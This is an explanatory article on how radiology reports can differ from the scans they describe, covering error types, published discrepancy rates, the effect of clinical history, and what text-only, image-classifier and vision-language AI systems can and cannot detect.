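# Radiology report discrepancies and when AI should trust the report over the scan

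## What is a radiology report, and how can it differ from the scan?

A radiology report is a written account of a medical scan, written by a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading images. The doctor who asked for the scan relies on the report to decide on treatment, and it stays in the patient's record for years. AI systems now read reports too, and some also read the scans. A report is one person's opinion of the images, so it can differ from what the scan shows.

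In an invented example, a woman has a CT scan (a stack of X-ray slices through the body) because her doctor suspects appendicitis. The radiologist sees an inflamed appendix and reports it. A few slices also show a 9-millimetre lesion in her liver, which the radiologist does not notice. The surgeon reads the report and removes the appendix. Her family doctor reads it a month later, and the next year a language model summarises her record for a new clinic. The report gives none of them any sign of the lesion, although anyone who opened the stored images could find it.

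### From request to addendum

A scan starts with a request from the referring doctor. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, last revised in 2025, calls for the request to include the patient's signs and symptoms and encourages a specific question. The radiologist reads this request alongside the images, so a missing or misleading history can lead them to misinterpret the scan. For this reason, the British equivalent, the Royal College of Radiologists' *Standards for interpretation and reporting of imaging investigations* (2025), recommends copying the referrer's text into the report so that a later reviewer can see what the radiologist knew.

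Once the radiographer has taken the images, they go into a digital archive. At many hospitals, an AI tool then analyses some types of scan, and the radiologist sees its output next to the images.

Sometimes the treating team cannot wait for a senior opinion. *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* (Dean, Qadi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a large hospital in Nottingham, England, handles this at night. A trainee reads the emergency CT and MRI scans and writes a preliminary report, which the ward acts on overnight. The next morning a consultant, a fully qualified senior radiologist, reviews the scan and the trainee's report together. The Canadian Association of Radiologists' *CAR Standard for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* (2010) warns that whoever writes a preliminary report may not have access to the patient's earlier scans.

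Doctors use preliminary reports even before a senior radiologist has validated them. In *How do non-radiologist physicians read and use the radiology report?*, Kassab, Bailly and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,253 French doctors. Only 1.7% said they ignore a preliminary report until it is validated, and 14.8% said they treat it as final. The response rate was 7.4% and most respondents were under 35, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the sample would have to be very unusual to reverse the overall finding.

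The radiologist responsible for the final report signs it. Its readers include the referring doctor, often the patient, and any radiologist who later compares a new scan with the old one. If it differs significantly from the preliminary version, the American College of Radiology expects the radiologist to make sure the treating doctor is told. The College calls the final report the "definitive documentation" of the examination, which describes its place in the record. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, cautions against expecting reports to be settled truth, because they are opinions that a radiologist reaches by weighing evidence.

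Radiologists correct a signed report by adding an addendum. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Standards for radiology events and learning meetings* (2020) includes a model addendum, which states neutrally that a second look at the images revealed a 1 cm lung lesion and gives the date and the name of the clinician who has been told. It also describes what goes wrong without an addendum, when a radiologist gives a different opinion aloud at a meeting and the clinician writes it in the patient's notes, but the radiology system still holds the original. Software that draws only on the radiology system would then pick up the superseded opinion.

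### Findings and impression

Most reports have two main parts. In the findings section, the radiologist describes what is visible, organ by organ or problem by problem, with sizes and locations. The impression, which some hospitals call the "conclusion" or "opinion", summarizes what the findings mean and what to do next. For the invented patient, a complete findings section would have recorded a 9 mm low-density lesion in the right lobe of the liver, and the impression might have been "probable cyst, ultrasound to confirm". Very short reports, such as those for a simple X-ray, may have no separate impression.

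Doctors read the impression, or conclusion, more consistently than the findings. In the French survey, 81% of doctors said they always read the conclusion, 37.5% said they always read the findings, and 17.4% said they usually read only the conclusion. More than half (55.7%) copy the conclusion word for word into their own notes, and another 39.5% shorten or reword it. Those copies don't change when a radiologist later adds an addendum to the original report. About a tenth of the doctors look at the images without reading the report.

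### Kinds of difference

The right-hand column of the table below gives the least material a reader would need to notice each problem.

| Kind of difference | Example | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Miss | The CT shows a liver lesion and the report has nothing about it | The images |
| Overcall | The radiologist reports a lung nodule that is really a blood vessel seen end-on | The images |
| Wrong interpretation | The radiologist sees a liver metastasis and calls it a harmless cyst | The images, often with a later scan or biopsy |
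| Wrong side or measurement | A fracture of the right shinbone becomes "left"; 5 mm becomes 5 cm | The text, if another part of it disagrees; otherwise the images |
| Dictation error | "Bile" appears where the radiologist said "bowel" | The text, if the result is nonsense; otherwise the images |
| Impression contradicts findings | The findings include a clear fracture line; the impression is "no definite fracture" | The text, though only the images settle which half is right |
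| Correct finding, never acted on | The radiologist reports a possible lung cancer and nobody follows it up | The rest of the patient's record |

Misses are the largest group. Brady attributes 60–80% of radiologists' errors to perception, where the abnormality is visible but the radiologist does not register it, and the remainder to misjudging something the radiologist did see. The Nottingham figures fit: of 56 discrepancies serious enough to affect care, 45 were misses and 11 misinterpretations. (Dean and colleagues used only those two categories, so their split gives no separate count of overcalls.)

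The liver lesion in the invented case is an example of a familiar error called satisfaction of search, in which a radiologist who has found one abnormality may stop looking for others. *Errors, discrepancies and underlying bias in radiology with case examples* describes a real case in which a 48-year-old man fell two metres, and the on-call radiologist reported one fracture in a neck vertebra but missed a second in the same bone. Satisfaction of search accounted for 22% of the 1,269 errors in a collection from a US Army hospital that Brady summarises. In another 6%, the radiologist relied uncritically on the previous report and repeated its mistake when reading the new scan.

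Some slips of wording reverse a report's meaning. *Revealing the most common reporting errors through data mining* found that the words senior radiologists changed most often when correcting trainees' reports were "one", "none", "right" and "left". Brady's department once signed off a toe X-ray report containing the phrase "mild metatarsus penis various", probably because of voice-recognition software. No reader would act on that phrase, but a missing "no" before "fracture" is harder to notice because the sentence still makes sense. *Detecting Laterality Errors in Combined Radiographic Studies* lists the removal of a patient's only working kidney among the possible results of wrong-side errors.

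The last row of the table covers failures of communication, in which the report itself may be faultless. The Society of Radiographers' *Communication failures put patients at risk* (2019) describes a case from England in which a woman had a chest X-ray during a stay on a cardiac ward. The report raised a possible lung cancer, but it came after she had gone home. Letters to the cardiac team and her family doctor never arrived, and nobody acted on an email that did. She went more than three months without treatment and died a few months later. Only 0.08% of errors in the Army collection were of this kind, but *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* argues that such figures are probably too low because these failures are hard to trace. In its example, a radiologist reported a brain metastasis to a surgeon, who assumed the cancer team already knew, and a year later the metastasis had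 grown.

Errors are easier to detect from the text alone when the report contradicts itself. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, a study at two Chinese hospitals, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) listed such errors: contradictions between findings and impression, wrong sides, wrong words, and technical slips such as a wrong unit. Their list also includes "omissions", which they define as findings that appear in one part of the report but not the other. They deliberately excluded abnormalities that are absent from the whole report, because only the images can reveal them. A text check can also miss a wrong side if the radiologist writes "left" in both the findings and the impression when the abnormality is on the right.

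### Discrepancy, error and negligence

Brady separates three terms that people outside radiology often confuse: discrepancy, error and negligence. A discrepancy is a difference of opinion about a scan, which leaves open who is right and whether anyone is to blame. An error implies that there was a correct answer and that the radiologist should have reached it. Brady considers the usual test for error, a substantial departure from the consensus of one's peers, to be loose. Negligence concerns the care the radiologist took, whatever the result. Brady quotes a Wisconsin appeals court, which reasoned that a radiologist can examine an X-ray with proper skill and care and still miss something an average colleague would have found.

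The British standards of 2020 give a working rule for this. If most radiologists could reasonably have been expected to see the liver lesion at the time, missing it is an error. If the lesion becomes recognisable only once a later scan shows a bigger one in the same place, there is a discrepancy but no error.

The rule is hard to apply fairly because reviewers can't ignore an outcome they already know. Brady cites a 1993 study by Harvey and colleagues, who reviewed the earlier mammograms of women later diagnosed with breast cancer. Reviewers found signs of cancer in 41% of cases when they did not know the outcome and in 75% when they did. The images were the same, so a good part of what looks like error in retrospect comes from knowing where to look.

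Definitions of "discrepancy" also vary. In the 2020 standards, the term covers all differences, including errors. Their successor, the Royal College of Radiologists' *Standards for Radiology Events and Learning Meetings (REALMs)* (2026), is a consultation draft whose glossary separates discrepancies from errors and reserves "discrepancy" for cases where reasonable radiologists might differ. An obvious miss is therefore a discrepancy under the 2020 standards but not under the draft. The broad sense suits research better because researchers can count differences between two readings without first deciding who was right. Dean and colleagues use it, counting any difference that the reviewing consultant identified.

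### Three kinds of AI system

AI systems that work with scans and reports receive different inputs. A text-only model is a language model that gets the report or a question about the patient, but no image. Wang and colleagues used one, Alibaba's Qwen3, to look for mistakes in report text. Such a model can detect that the fracture in the findings is missing from the impression. It cannot detect the woman's liver lesion, however capable it is, because its input contains no information about the lesion.

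An image classifier takes only the image and scores each finding that its developers trained it to detect. The hospital or the vendor sets a threshold, and scores above it count as positive. These tools have narrow uses, such as spotting lung nodules on chest X-rays, and the British draft warns about abnormalities that fall outside a tool's scope. A classifier built for appendicitis, for example, would not assess the liver. Because the classifier doesn't receive the radiologist's report, a person or a second program has to compare its results with the report.

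A vision-language model takes images and text together and answers in text. Given the woman's CT and report and asked whether they agree, it could in principle find the lesion and note that the report omits it. Having both inputs creates a problem that the other two systems do not have. If the model answers "no liver lesion", it may be relying on the images or only on the fact that the report does not mention one, and the wording does not show which.

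### Measuring how well a system does

Researchers score these systems against a reference standard, which they treat as the truth. It may be an expert panel, a biopsy or the senior radiologist's final report, and each of them can be wrong.

Suppose an AI compares 1,000 reports with their scans and flags suspected misses. In this invented example, an expert panel serves as the reference standard and has found misses in 50 of the 1,000 reports.

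| | Panel: miss | Panel: no miss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags the report | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| AI does not flag it | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real misses that the AI flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of sound reports that it does not flag, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. A radiologist who follows up every flag will therefore find nothing wrong with the report in about seven cases out of ten.

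Positive predictive value also depends on how common the problem is. If only 10 of the 1,000 reports contained a miss, an AI with the same sensitivity and specificity would raise 8 correct flags and 99 false ones, and its positive predictive value would fall to about 7%. A test set with an unusually high share of errors will therefore make a system's flags look more trustworthy than they would be in routine practice.

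Wang and colleagues tested Qwen3 on 95,582 real reports, of which 4.6% contained an error confirmed by two senior radiologists. The model's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.99. About one flag in ten was still a false alarm (a positive predictive value of 0.90), because sound reports outnumbered faulty ones by roughly twenty to one. The two radiologists read only the text of the reports, not the scans. They would have counted the report on the woman's appendix, which left out her liver lesion, as free of errors, and the study would have marked a model correct for passing it.

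## How often are radiology reports wrong?

Someone has to look at the scan again to find a miss like the woman's liver lesion, and researchers have organised such second looks since the 1940s. Most of their published error rates range from under 1% to about 30%, and a few are much higher. Much of that spread comes from what the researchers counted and who did the second reading. The most comparable recent studies cover emergency scans that on-call doctors, mostly trainees, read outside normal hours. A senior radiologist later changes roughly one in six or seven of those reports, and about one in 17 in a way that could affect treatment.

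### Where 3–5% and 30% come from

The figure of 30% goes back to L. Henry Garland, a Californian radiologist who began publishing on diagnostic error in 1949, when health services were X-raying large populations for tuberculosis. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) describes a trial from those years that compared four kinds of image and found that the readers differed from one another more than the image types did. Garland found that experienced radiologists missed about 30% of the chest films that showed disease and reported disease on 2% of those that did not. They also disagreed with their own earlier readings 20% of the time.

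In a 1959 paper, Garland explained why one reader can have two error rates. Suppose ten of 100 films show disease. A radiologist who misses three of the ten and reports disease in two of the other 90 has misread 5% of the films. But the point of reading the films is to find the patients with disease, and the radiologist has missed 30% of them.

The commonly cited error rate of 3–5% is a percentage of all scans. Brady takes it from the American radiologist Leonard Berlin, who drew on three American quality programmes. In one, which Siegle and colleagues published in 1998, a team of radiologists re-read 11,094 examinations from six community hospitals and disagreed with 4.4% of the reports. A trial of RADPEER, the American College of Radiology's scheme for scoring colleagues' reports, covered more than 20,000 examinations and found a rate of 3–3.5%. The third programme, with 26 radiologists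 and 6,703 cases, found 3.48%. The last two date from the early 2000s, so the evidence for the figure was already more than 20 years old when Dean and colleagues cited it in 2026.

The different denominators don't fully explain the gap between the two figures. If radiologists miss 30% of abnormal scans and overcall 2% of normal ones, their total error rate is 0.30p + 0.02(1 − p), where p is the share of scans that are abnormal. That comes to 4% only if p is about 7%. This is plausible for a tuberculosis survey, but hospital patients have scans because something seems to be wrong with them. If half the scans are abnormal, the formula gives 16%. Either second readers in quality programmes leave many errors unflagged or Garland's films were harder than the average abnormal scan, and probably both are true.

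Discrepancy rates are also high when the second reader cannot see the first report. In a 2010 study at Massachusetts General Hospital that Brady describes, three experienced abdominal radiologists re-read 60 CT scans without knowing the original interpretation. They had major disagreements with their colleagues' reports in 26% of cases and with their own earlier reports in 32%.

The highest figures come from studies that re-examine older images of patients known to have cancer. Brady lists a 1999 study of lung cancers on chest X-rays in which radiologists had missed 19%. The missed tumours had a median diameter of 16 mm, and diagnosis was delayed by a median of 472 days. In a 1983 screening study, 90% of the lung cancers were visible in retrospect on earlier X-rays. That 90% is a poor guide to what the first radiologist could have found, because the reviewers already knew the patients had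 cancer.

Michael Bruno of Penn State argues in *Human Error In Radiology*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, that the error rate has not changed since 1949, so the cause must be a human factor that better technology doesn't fix. The comparison is loose because Garland's readers looked at chest films, while radiologists today search CT and MRI scans for lesions that a 1949 film would not have shown. A constant error rate on a harder task could still mean that radiologists have improved.

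### Second readings in everyday practice

Three recent studies have nearly the same design. Dean and colleagues compared three weeks of trainees' overnight reports from Nottingham in 2022 with the consultants' versions from the next morning. *The Accuracy of On-Call CT Reporting in Teleradiology Networks* (Storjohann, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) did the same for 21 months of after-hours CT in Greifswald, Germany, where trainees wrote 69% of the reports. *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies* (Vijayakumar, Rama Krishnan and colleagues, 2024) covered a year of on-call CT at a hospital in Pondicherry, India.

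| Study | Scans | Any discrepancy | Could affect treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean and colleagues, Nottingham | 993 CT and MRI | 144 (14.5%) | 56 (5.6%) |
| Storjohann and colleagues, Greifswald | 7,209 CT | 1,215 (16.9%) | 433 (6.0%) |
| Vijayakumar and colleagues, Pondicherry | 1,250 CT | 175 (14.0%) | 75 (6.0%) |

The results from three hospitals in three countries are strikingly close once differences in how the studies define their labels are taken into account. Dean and colleagues use "major" only for the 18 discrepancies (1.8%) that might affect the patient's long-term outcome. Vijayakumar and colleagues use it for any difference that could significantly change diagnosis or treatment. Comparing the two "major" rates directly would make the Indian trainees seem three times as error-prone.

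Larger American studies report much lower rates. Mellnick and colleagues at Washington University in St Louis reviewed trainees' after-hours work from January 2013 to December 2014. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Rates of Critical Discrepancies for On-call Resident Radiologists*, they found 2,169 discrepancies in 153,420 examinations, or 1.4%, a tenth of the Nottingham rate. They classed ten of the discrepancies as critical.

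Some of the difference comes from the mix of scans. The St Louis total includes plain X-rays and ultrasound, which produce fewer discrepancies than CT or MRI. In Weinberg and colleagues' *Radiology resident preliminary reporting* (2015), which covers 135,902 scored trainee reports from a Texas programme, major discrepancies occurred in 3.7% of MRI reports, 2.4% of CT, 1.4% of X-rays and 0.6% of ultrasound. The gap was wider at a children's hospital, where *Overnight radiology resident discrepancies at a large pediatric hospital* (2022) gives discrepancy rates of 11.22% for MRI and 0.56% for ultrasound. Rates also vary by body part. In Nottingham, consultants changed 21.6% of reports on the chest, abdomen and pelvis but only 5.4% of those on blood vessels.

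However, the mix of scans is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference, because in Weinberg's data even CT has less than twice the rate of X-ray. Differences in what people record probably matter more. In Greifswald, researchers compared the two versions of each report and highlighted every apparent difference, while a busy department that keeps its own log may never record a small amendment.

In a Toronto study, *Clinical impact of diagnostic imaging discrepancy by radiology trainees*, Friedman, Merman and Chopra (2013) asked 40 emergency doctors to record misreadings in a binder if they had to call a patient back, change treatment or worry about the consequences. In six months, the doctors recorded misreadings in only 28 of 18,185 studies, about 0.15%. Almost two-thirds of the studies were X-rays. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that under-reporting was likely, and they did not check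 the binder against the radiology system, so 0.15% is best read as a minimum.

Studies also disagree about whether experience helps. Discrepancies fell from 18% among first-year trainees in Pondicherry to 7% among third-years, although the counts by year add up to 152 rather than the reported total of 175. In Texas the major rate fell only slightly, from 1.8% to 1.5%. In St Louis the rate rose with seniority, from 1.31% to 1.88%, and in Nottingham there was no clear relation. One explanation, which Storjohann and colleagues attribute to Mellnick's group among others, is that senior trainees carry more responsibility. If they also get the harder scans, comparing raw rates between years will hide any improvement in skill.

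Storjohann and colleagues compared on-call radiologists' reports on scans from their own hospital with their reports on scans sent from eight smaller hospitals through a teleradiology network. The researchers expected more discrepancies in the remote reports because the radiologists could not open earlier images or speak to the patient. They found clinically important changes in 98 of 1,700 remote reports (5.8%) and 335 of 5,509 in-house reports (6.1%). The same 20 radiologists did both kinds of work, which makes the comparison fairer than most. However, the researchers excluded reports that someone had edited before the next weekday, and these were more common in-house (3.9% against 1.2%). If many of those edits corrected errors, the true in-house rate was higher than 6.1%.

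### How the second reader changes the rate

Fully qualified radiologists also disagree with one another. Geijer and Geijer collected 46 studies in which one specialist re-read another's scans, leaving out trainees and screening programmes, and found discrepancy rates from 0.4% to 22%. The lowest rate came from a study in which specialists in brain imaging re-read 1,081 emergency head CTs and found four clinically significant errors. The highest came from a study in which specialists in children's imaging had major disagreements with 22% of 773 reports on cases referred to a children's hospital.

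A second reader with more specialised knowledge usually finds more to change. The clearest example in the review is a 2014 American study of after-hours body CT scans first reported by general radiologists. Core members of the abdominal imaging division found major discrepancies in 4.4% of the scans they re-read, while colleagues who worked there only part of the time found them in 2.0%. The contrast was similar in brain imaging, where 2% of cases had a clinically significant discrepancy when one neuroradiologist re-read another's work at the same institution. When neuroradiologists at a British second-opinion service re-read general radiologists' work, they found major discrepancies in 13% of cases.

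Such differences are partly due to selection, because doctors tend to send puzzling scans for a second opinion. In a Norwegian study of abdominal CT, the first radiologist chose which scans a colleague would check, and the colleague made clinically important changes to 14% of those reports. That figure is weak evidence about the scans that weren't chosen.

Pooled estimates have the same problems. Wu and colleagues combined 58 studies of adult CT and found a total discrepancy rate between 7 and 8%, according to Health Imaging's *Reference ranges identified for discrepancy rates in adult CT studies*. *On-Call Radiology Resident Preliminary Report Major Discrepancies* (Szymanski, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) is a meta-analysis of only the major discrepancies in trainees' reports. Leaving out trivial amendments is sensible, but hospitals define "major" differently. Earlier estimates of the major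 discrepancy rate range from 0.3% to 10%, according to Practical Reviews' *Most After-Hours Resident CT Report Discrepancies Are Minor*. A department would learn more about its own rate by re-reading a few hundred of its own scans than from any pooled average.

### Why radiologists make errors

The US Army collection mentioned earlier is the source of a widely used classification, which Kim and Mansfield published in 2014. They sorted 1,269 errors by fully qualified radiologists that one hospital had discussed at case conferences over eight years. Brady gives these shares, which add up to about 93%:

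| Type of error | What happened | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Under-reading | The abnormality was visible, but the radiologist did not report it | 42% |
| Satisfaction of search | The radiologist found one abnormality and stopped looking | 22% |
| Faulty reasoning | The radiologist saw the abnormality but gave the wrong cause | 9% |
| Outside the area of interest | The abnormality was visible at the edge of the scan or away from the organ in question | 7% |
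| Satisfaction of report | The radiologist relied uncritically on the previous report | 6% |
| Earlier scans not consulted | The radiologist did not look at available older images | 5% |
| Poor clinical history | The request was inaccurate or incomplete | 2% |
| Failed communication | A correct report did not reach the referring doctor | 0.08% |

Under-reading, satisfaction of search and abnormalities outside the area of interest together account for 71% of the errors. In all three, the radiologist overlooked something visible. Many of the abnormalities outside the area of interest were on the first or last images of a CT or MRI series, where the radiologist may not have been paying full attention. Failed communication accounted for only one case (0.08%).

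In an experiment on satisfaction of search, radiologists reported 75% of the abnormalities in examinations that had one or two, but only 41% in examinations that had three or more. This suggests that patients with the most abnormalities are also the most likely to have one missed.

Under-reading is the largest category but the least informative, because researchers still cannot explain why a trained reader overlooks something that is obvious on a second look. The shares also depend on which cases the hospital chose to discuss. Plain X-rays made up 54% of them, so a department that mostly reads CT might get a different breakdown.

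### Harm and lawsuits

The trainee studies found little lasting harm. Dean and colleagues checked the notes of their discrepant cases two years later and found no documented harm, even among the 18 major ones. In Pondicherry, ten of the 75 major discrepancies delayed treatment, but none led to an adverse outcome. The Toronto cases were more serious because the emergency doctors had selected them as important. Of the 28 patients, 19 had already left the emergency department when the correction arrived, and 16 needed a major change in care, such as admission, an urgent referral or surgery. The doctors thought the misreading had caused extra pain in five cases and extra illness in three, with no deaths.

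Senior radiologists caught these errors quickly, in Toronto after an average of 8.6 hours. These results suggest that prompt review prevents most of the harm, but they are much weaker evidence about wrong reports that a senior radiologist has already signed, since nobody is due to look at those scans again. The 472-day median delay for missed lung cancers is probably a better indication of what can follow. Even when a correction is prompt, the patient can be hard to reach. In St Louis, 502 patients had gone home before the discrepancy was found, and the hospital lost touch with 8% of those whose findings were less urgent.

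Disagreement about a cancer scan often doesn't change the patient's treatment. Brady cites a 2008 study in which radiologists disagreed about 31–37% of cancer CTs, and treatment changed for up to 23% of patients. In an earlier American study in Geijer and Geijer's review, a second reader had major disagreements with 17% of reports on cancer patients, but treatment changed in only 3%.

Lawsuits are an imperfect way to count serious errors. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* (2026) summarises a study by Kumari and colleagues at the University of Chicago, who analysed payments in a national database of 399,568 US malpractice cases across all specialties from September 1990 to December 2024. Diagnostic error featured in 71.3% of radiology claims, compared with 27.6% in other specialties, and 64.2% of radiology claims involved a severe outcome, compared with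 32.3%. The average radiology payment rose from $184,000 before 2010 to $344,197 afterwards.

None of these figures is an error rate. The 71.3% is a share of claims, and the database does not count the reports that radiologists read correctly. It also contains only claims that ended in a payment, so each patient had to learn of the error, allege harm from it and sue. The American College of Radiology names a poor relationship with the doctor as one of the most common reasons for suing, and most patients do not know who read their scan. Brady cites research showing that the result of a lawsuit often depends on how disabled the patient is, regardless of whether the doctor was negligent. The miss of the woman's liver lesion will appear in such a database if the lesion is a cancer and she sues successfully, but not if it is a harmless cyst.

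### When the second reader is wrong

Most of these studies treat the second reading as the reference standard, but second readers make mistakes too. Geijer and Geijer list two studies that could compare some second opinions with a final diagnosis or other reference standard. Neuroradiologists' second opinions were more accurate than the original reports in 84% of those cases, and paediatric radiologists' in 90%. Both studies used specialists as second readers, so a second reader with the same qualifications as the first would presumably be right less often. In a British review of cancer scans, a second specialist found serious errors in four of 124 cases that the first specialist had re-read. The problem is clearest with the Boston radiologists who disagreed with their own reports 32% of the time, since each was both the first reader and the reference standard.

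A study that compares two readers' reports reveals their disagreements, but if both readers miss the same finding, the study records an agreement. One of the researchers in AuntMinnie's *Experience matters*, an article on trainees' misses in trauma patients, acknowledges that their study did not cover findings that both the trainee and the senior radiologist missed.

Shared misses are common when a finding is hard to see. In a Dutch study from 2001 that Geijer and Geijer include, a single radiologist reading chest X-rays found 33% of the lung cancers. Two radiologists working separately found 46%, so both missed the other 54%. If their misses had been unrelated, both would have missed only 0.67 × 0.67, or 45%. A second radiologist is therefore more likely than average to miss a tumour that the first one missed. The second reader also added false alarms, which lowered specificity from 92%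 to 87%.

A study that checks reports against a second reader can overstate the first reader's errors by counting the second reader's mistakes against the first. It can also understate them, because it leaves out findings that both readers missed. For early lung cancer on a chest X-ray, the understatement is likely to be much larger. Detecting these shared misses requires other evidence, such as a biopsy, a later scan or an AI reading of the images.

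### Forty million errors a year

Brady's review includes an estimate that radiologists make about 40 million errors a year worldwide, calculated by multiplying one billion scans by an error rate of 4%. Both numbers are round, and most of the uncertainty is in the error rate. It comes from the American quality programmes of 1998 to the early 2000s, whose reviewers measured how often radiologists disagreed but did not establish who was right. Applying it worldwide also assumes that hospitals everywhere have similar scans, equipment and staff.

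The estimated total depends heavily on which study's rate is used. The St Louis rate of 1.4% would give 14 million discrepancies a year, and the Nottingham rate of 14.5% would give 145 million. Neither the on-call work at those two hospitals nor the work of six American community hospitals in the 1990s is typical of radiology as a whole. A reasonable guess is that another radiologist would change tens of millions of reports a year in some way. The number of patients whose treatment would change is probably much smaller. In one American study of 512 trauma CTs, a second reader disagreed with 30% of the reports, and the disagreement changed the care of 2.3% of the patients.

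## What does the report add to the scan, and what does it leave out?

The radiologist who writes a report usually knows things that the scan does not show, such as the patient's symptoms, a biopsy result or what the same lung looked like three years ago. The radiologist also leaves out most of what the scan does show, so a difference between the report and the scan is not always a mistake.

### What radiologists use besides the images

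In 2015 an investigator at a cancer centre in Houston, Texas, watched five radiologists read their usual cases and noted every older scan and document they opened. The radiologists knew they were being observed but not what he was counting. For 62 reports, they opened 198 earlier scans and 285 documents, or about three scans and five documents per report, according to *Consultation and citation rates for prior imaging studies and documents in radiology* (Haygood, Mullins and colleagues, 2018). The documents were mostly doctors' notes (112), older radiology reports (104) and pathology reports (52).

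In their reports, the radiologists cited 59% of the scans they had consulted but only 1% of the documents, so a reader can't tell from a report what its author knew. Patients at a cancer centre return for years and build up long records, so radiologists in an emergency department would presumably have less to consult.

The extra material can change what an image means. An abnormal area on an MRI scan may look like a tumour, but a radiotherapy plan may show that it lies exactly where the patient received radiation. An AI system that has only the MRI cannot make that connection.

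Radiologists also often see more of the scan itself. They can scroll through every slice on a monitor that meets standards for brightness and resolution, whereas researchers often give AI models much less. In *Reporting Practice Matters*, Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nine models that write chest X-ray reports. The models received images and background details from the current examination only, and those that could not handle several views received only the frontal one.

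### How clinical history changes a reading

Radiologists generally read scans more accurately when they know why the patient is having one. *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* (Castillo, Steffens and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 20 studies, 16 of them on accuracy. In most of them, the same radiologists read a set of images twice, with different information each time. The table shows results from three of the studies.

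| Images | What the radiologists knew | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (1981) | An unrelated history, or one that suggested the abnormality | They found 38% of abnormalities, or 84% |
| Limb X-rays after an injury (1992) | A rough location such as "injured hand", or the exact site | 72% of readings were correct, or 80% |
| Head CT (2002) | A request that did not mention stroke, or one that did | They detected 38% of strokes, or 52% |
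| Brain MRI (2002) | The same | They detected about 95% of strokes either way |

The largest effect comes from an experiment with only seven cases. The radiologists also reported nine abnormalities that were not there, all of which the history had suggested. The stroke figures compare different patients, and those whose doctors wrote "stroke" on the request may have had more obvious strokes. The contrast between CT and MRI is still plausible, because an early stroke is often faint on CT and much clearer on MRI, so a hint about where to look helps more on CT.

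Other results show smaller gains or none. Two of the 16 studies found no effect on accuracy, and the median quality score in the review was 4 out of 9. Brady cites a 1997 experiment in which five experienced radiologists improved only from 77% to 80%. Inexperienced readers may gain more. In *Value of Clinical Information on Radiology Reports in Oncological Imaging*, three radiologists looked for primary tumours on the CT scans of 84 patients. With clinical information, the radiologist with one year's experience improved from 70% to 86% accuracy. The one with 15 years' experience improved from 85% to 92%, but that increase could be due to chance.

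A wrong history can make a reading worse. In one study in the review, radiologists reported on CT scans knowing only the patient's name, age and sex, and then saw the request. They changed 19 of 100 reports, mostly for the better, but in three of the five cases where the request was wrong, the report became less accurate. In *Effect of Clinical History on the Interpretation of Chest Radiographs*, researchers deliberately labelled some borderline chest X-rays of children with the wrong history, either "bronchiolitis" (a lung infection) or "well child". According to Castillo and colleagues, radiologists reported more signs of bronchiolitis on borderline normal images when the history suggested it. On borderline images of children who did have bronchiolitis, the history made no significant difference, so the false history did not clearly cause radiologists to miss disease.

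Missing information is probably a more common problem than false information. A 2018 study in the review compared 315 requests with the doctors' notes and found that gaps or errors in the request could have affected the reading in 43% of cases. *Diagnostic error and bias in the department of radiology* describes a 67-year-old man who had a CT after surgery for cancer of the oesophagus. The request form did not mention a suspected leak. The radiologists described the expected changes after surgery but missed a hole between his oesophagus and windpipe.

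Knowing a patient's history can make some radiologists more likely to report a finding and others less likely. In *Impact of Clinical History on Chest Radiograph Interpretation* (2013), Test, Shah and colleagues asked six radiologists to read 100 chest X-rays of children with suspected pneumonia, first without any history and six months later with it. The radiologists looked for the type of shadow most typical of bacterial pneumonia, and each changed their mind on an average of ten images. With the history, three became more likely to report the shadow and two less likely. For one three-year-old with a cough and crackles at the base of the left lung, four radiologists added the finding and one removed it.

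Agreement between the radiologists barely changed overall. The study could not show whether they became more accurate, because confirming which children had pneumonia would have required an invasive test such as a lung biopsy. The radiologists also did not do a second reading without the history, so some of the ten changes may be ordinary inconsistency.

Sources also disagree about when radiologists should read the history. *Errors in Radiology* advises them to look at the images first so that the history does not lead them into false positives. However, Castillo and colleagues describe a 1994 experiment with children's X-rays in which radiologists did best when they read the history first. They scored 0.745 that way, 0.693 when they read it after looking at the image, and 0.675 without it (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The difference between the last two scores was not statistically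 significant. If this result holds generally, radiologists who look at the images first may avoid some false positives but miss more abnormalities.

### Silence and denial

A radiologist who writes "no pneumothorax" is saying there is no air around the patient's lung. If the report does not mention pneumothorax, the radiologist may have looked and found none, missed one, thought a tiny one unimportant, or known that the ward was already treating one.

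Some radiologists list every normal finding, and others mention only the main abnormalities. They may also rule out a finding indirectly, writing "pleura appear normal" instead of "no pleural effusion". Jeong and colleagues tested how much these habits matter by having a language model rewrite real reports in different styles. Radiologists judged that 98.8% of 480 rewritten reports would lead to the same clinical decisions as the originals.

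The changes in style did affect automated scoring, in which a program compares a model's report with a radiologist's. When Jeong and colleagues condensed the normal findings in the radiologists' reports, a model called CheXOne moved from third place to first on one widely used measure, although its output had not changed. A program that compares reports finding by finding can therefore score a difference in style as a disagreement about what the scan shows.

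What radiologists mention also depends on what the referring doctor asked. In one experiment in Castillo's review, six radiologists read MRI scans of the neck and described abnormal vertebral arteries in all of the cases when the request asked about them, but in none when it didn't. A report's silence is therefore weak evidence about anything the doctor didn't ask about, such as the woman's liver lesion in the invented example, where the question was about her appendix.

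Some omissions are easy for a doctor to fill in. A radiologist who writes "congestive heart failure" may not add that the heart is enlarged. In *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports*, Rabaey, Moon and colleagues (2025) tried to restore such findings automatically. For each of 14 common diagnoses, experts listed the findings that accompany it more than 80% of the time, and a program added them to any report that contained the diagnosis. This makes the reports more complete, but the additions are based on what is typical of the disease, not on the patient's scan, so at the 80% threshold an added finding could be wrong in up to one patient in five.

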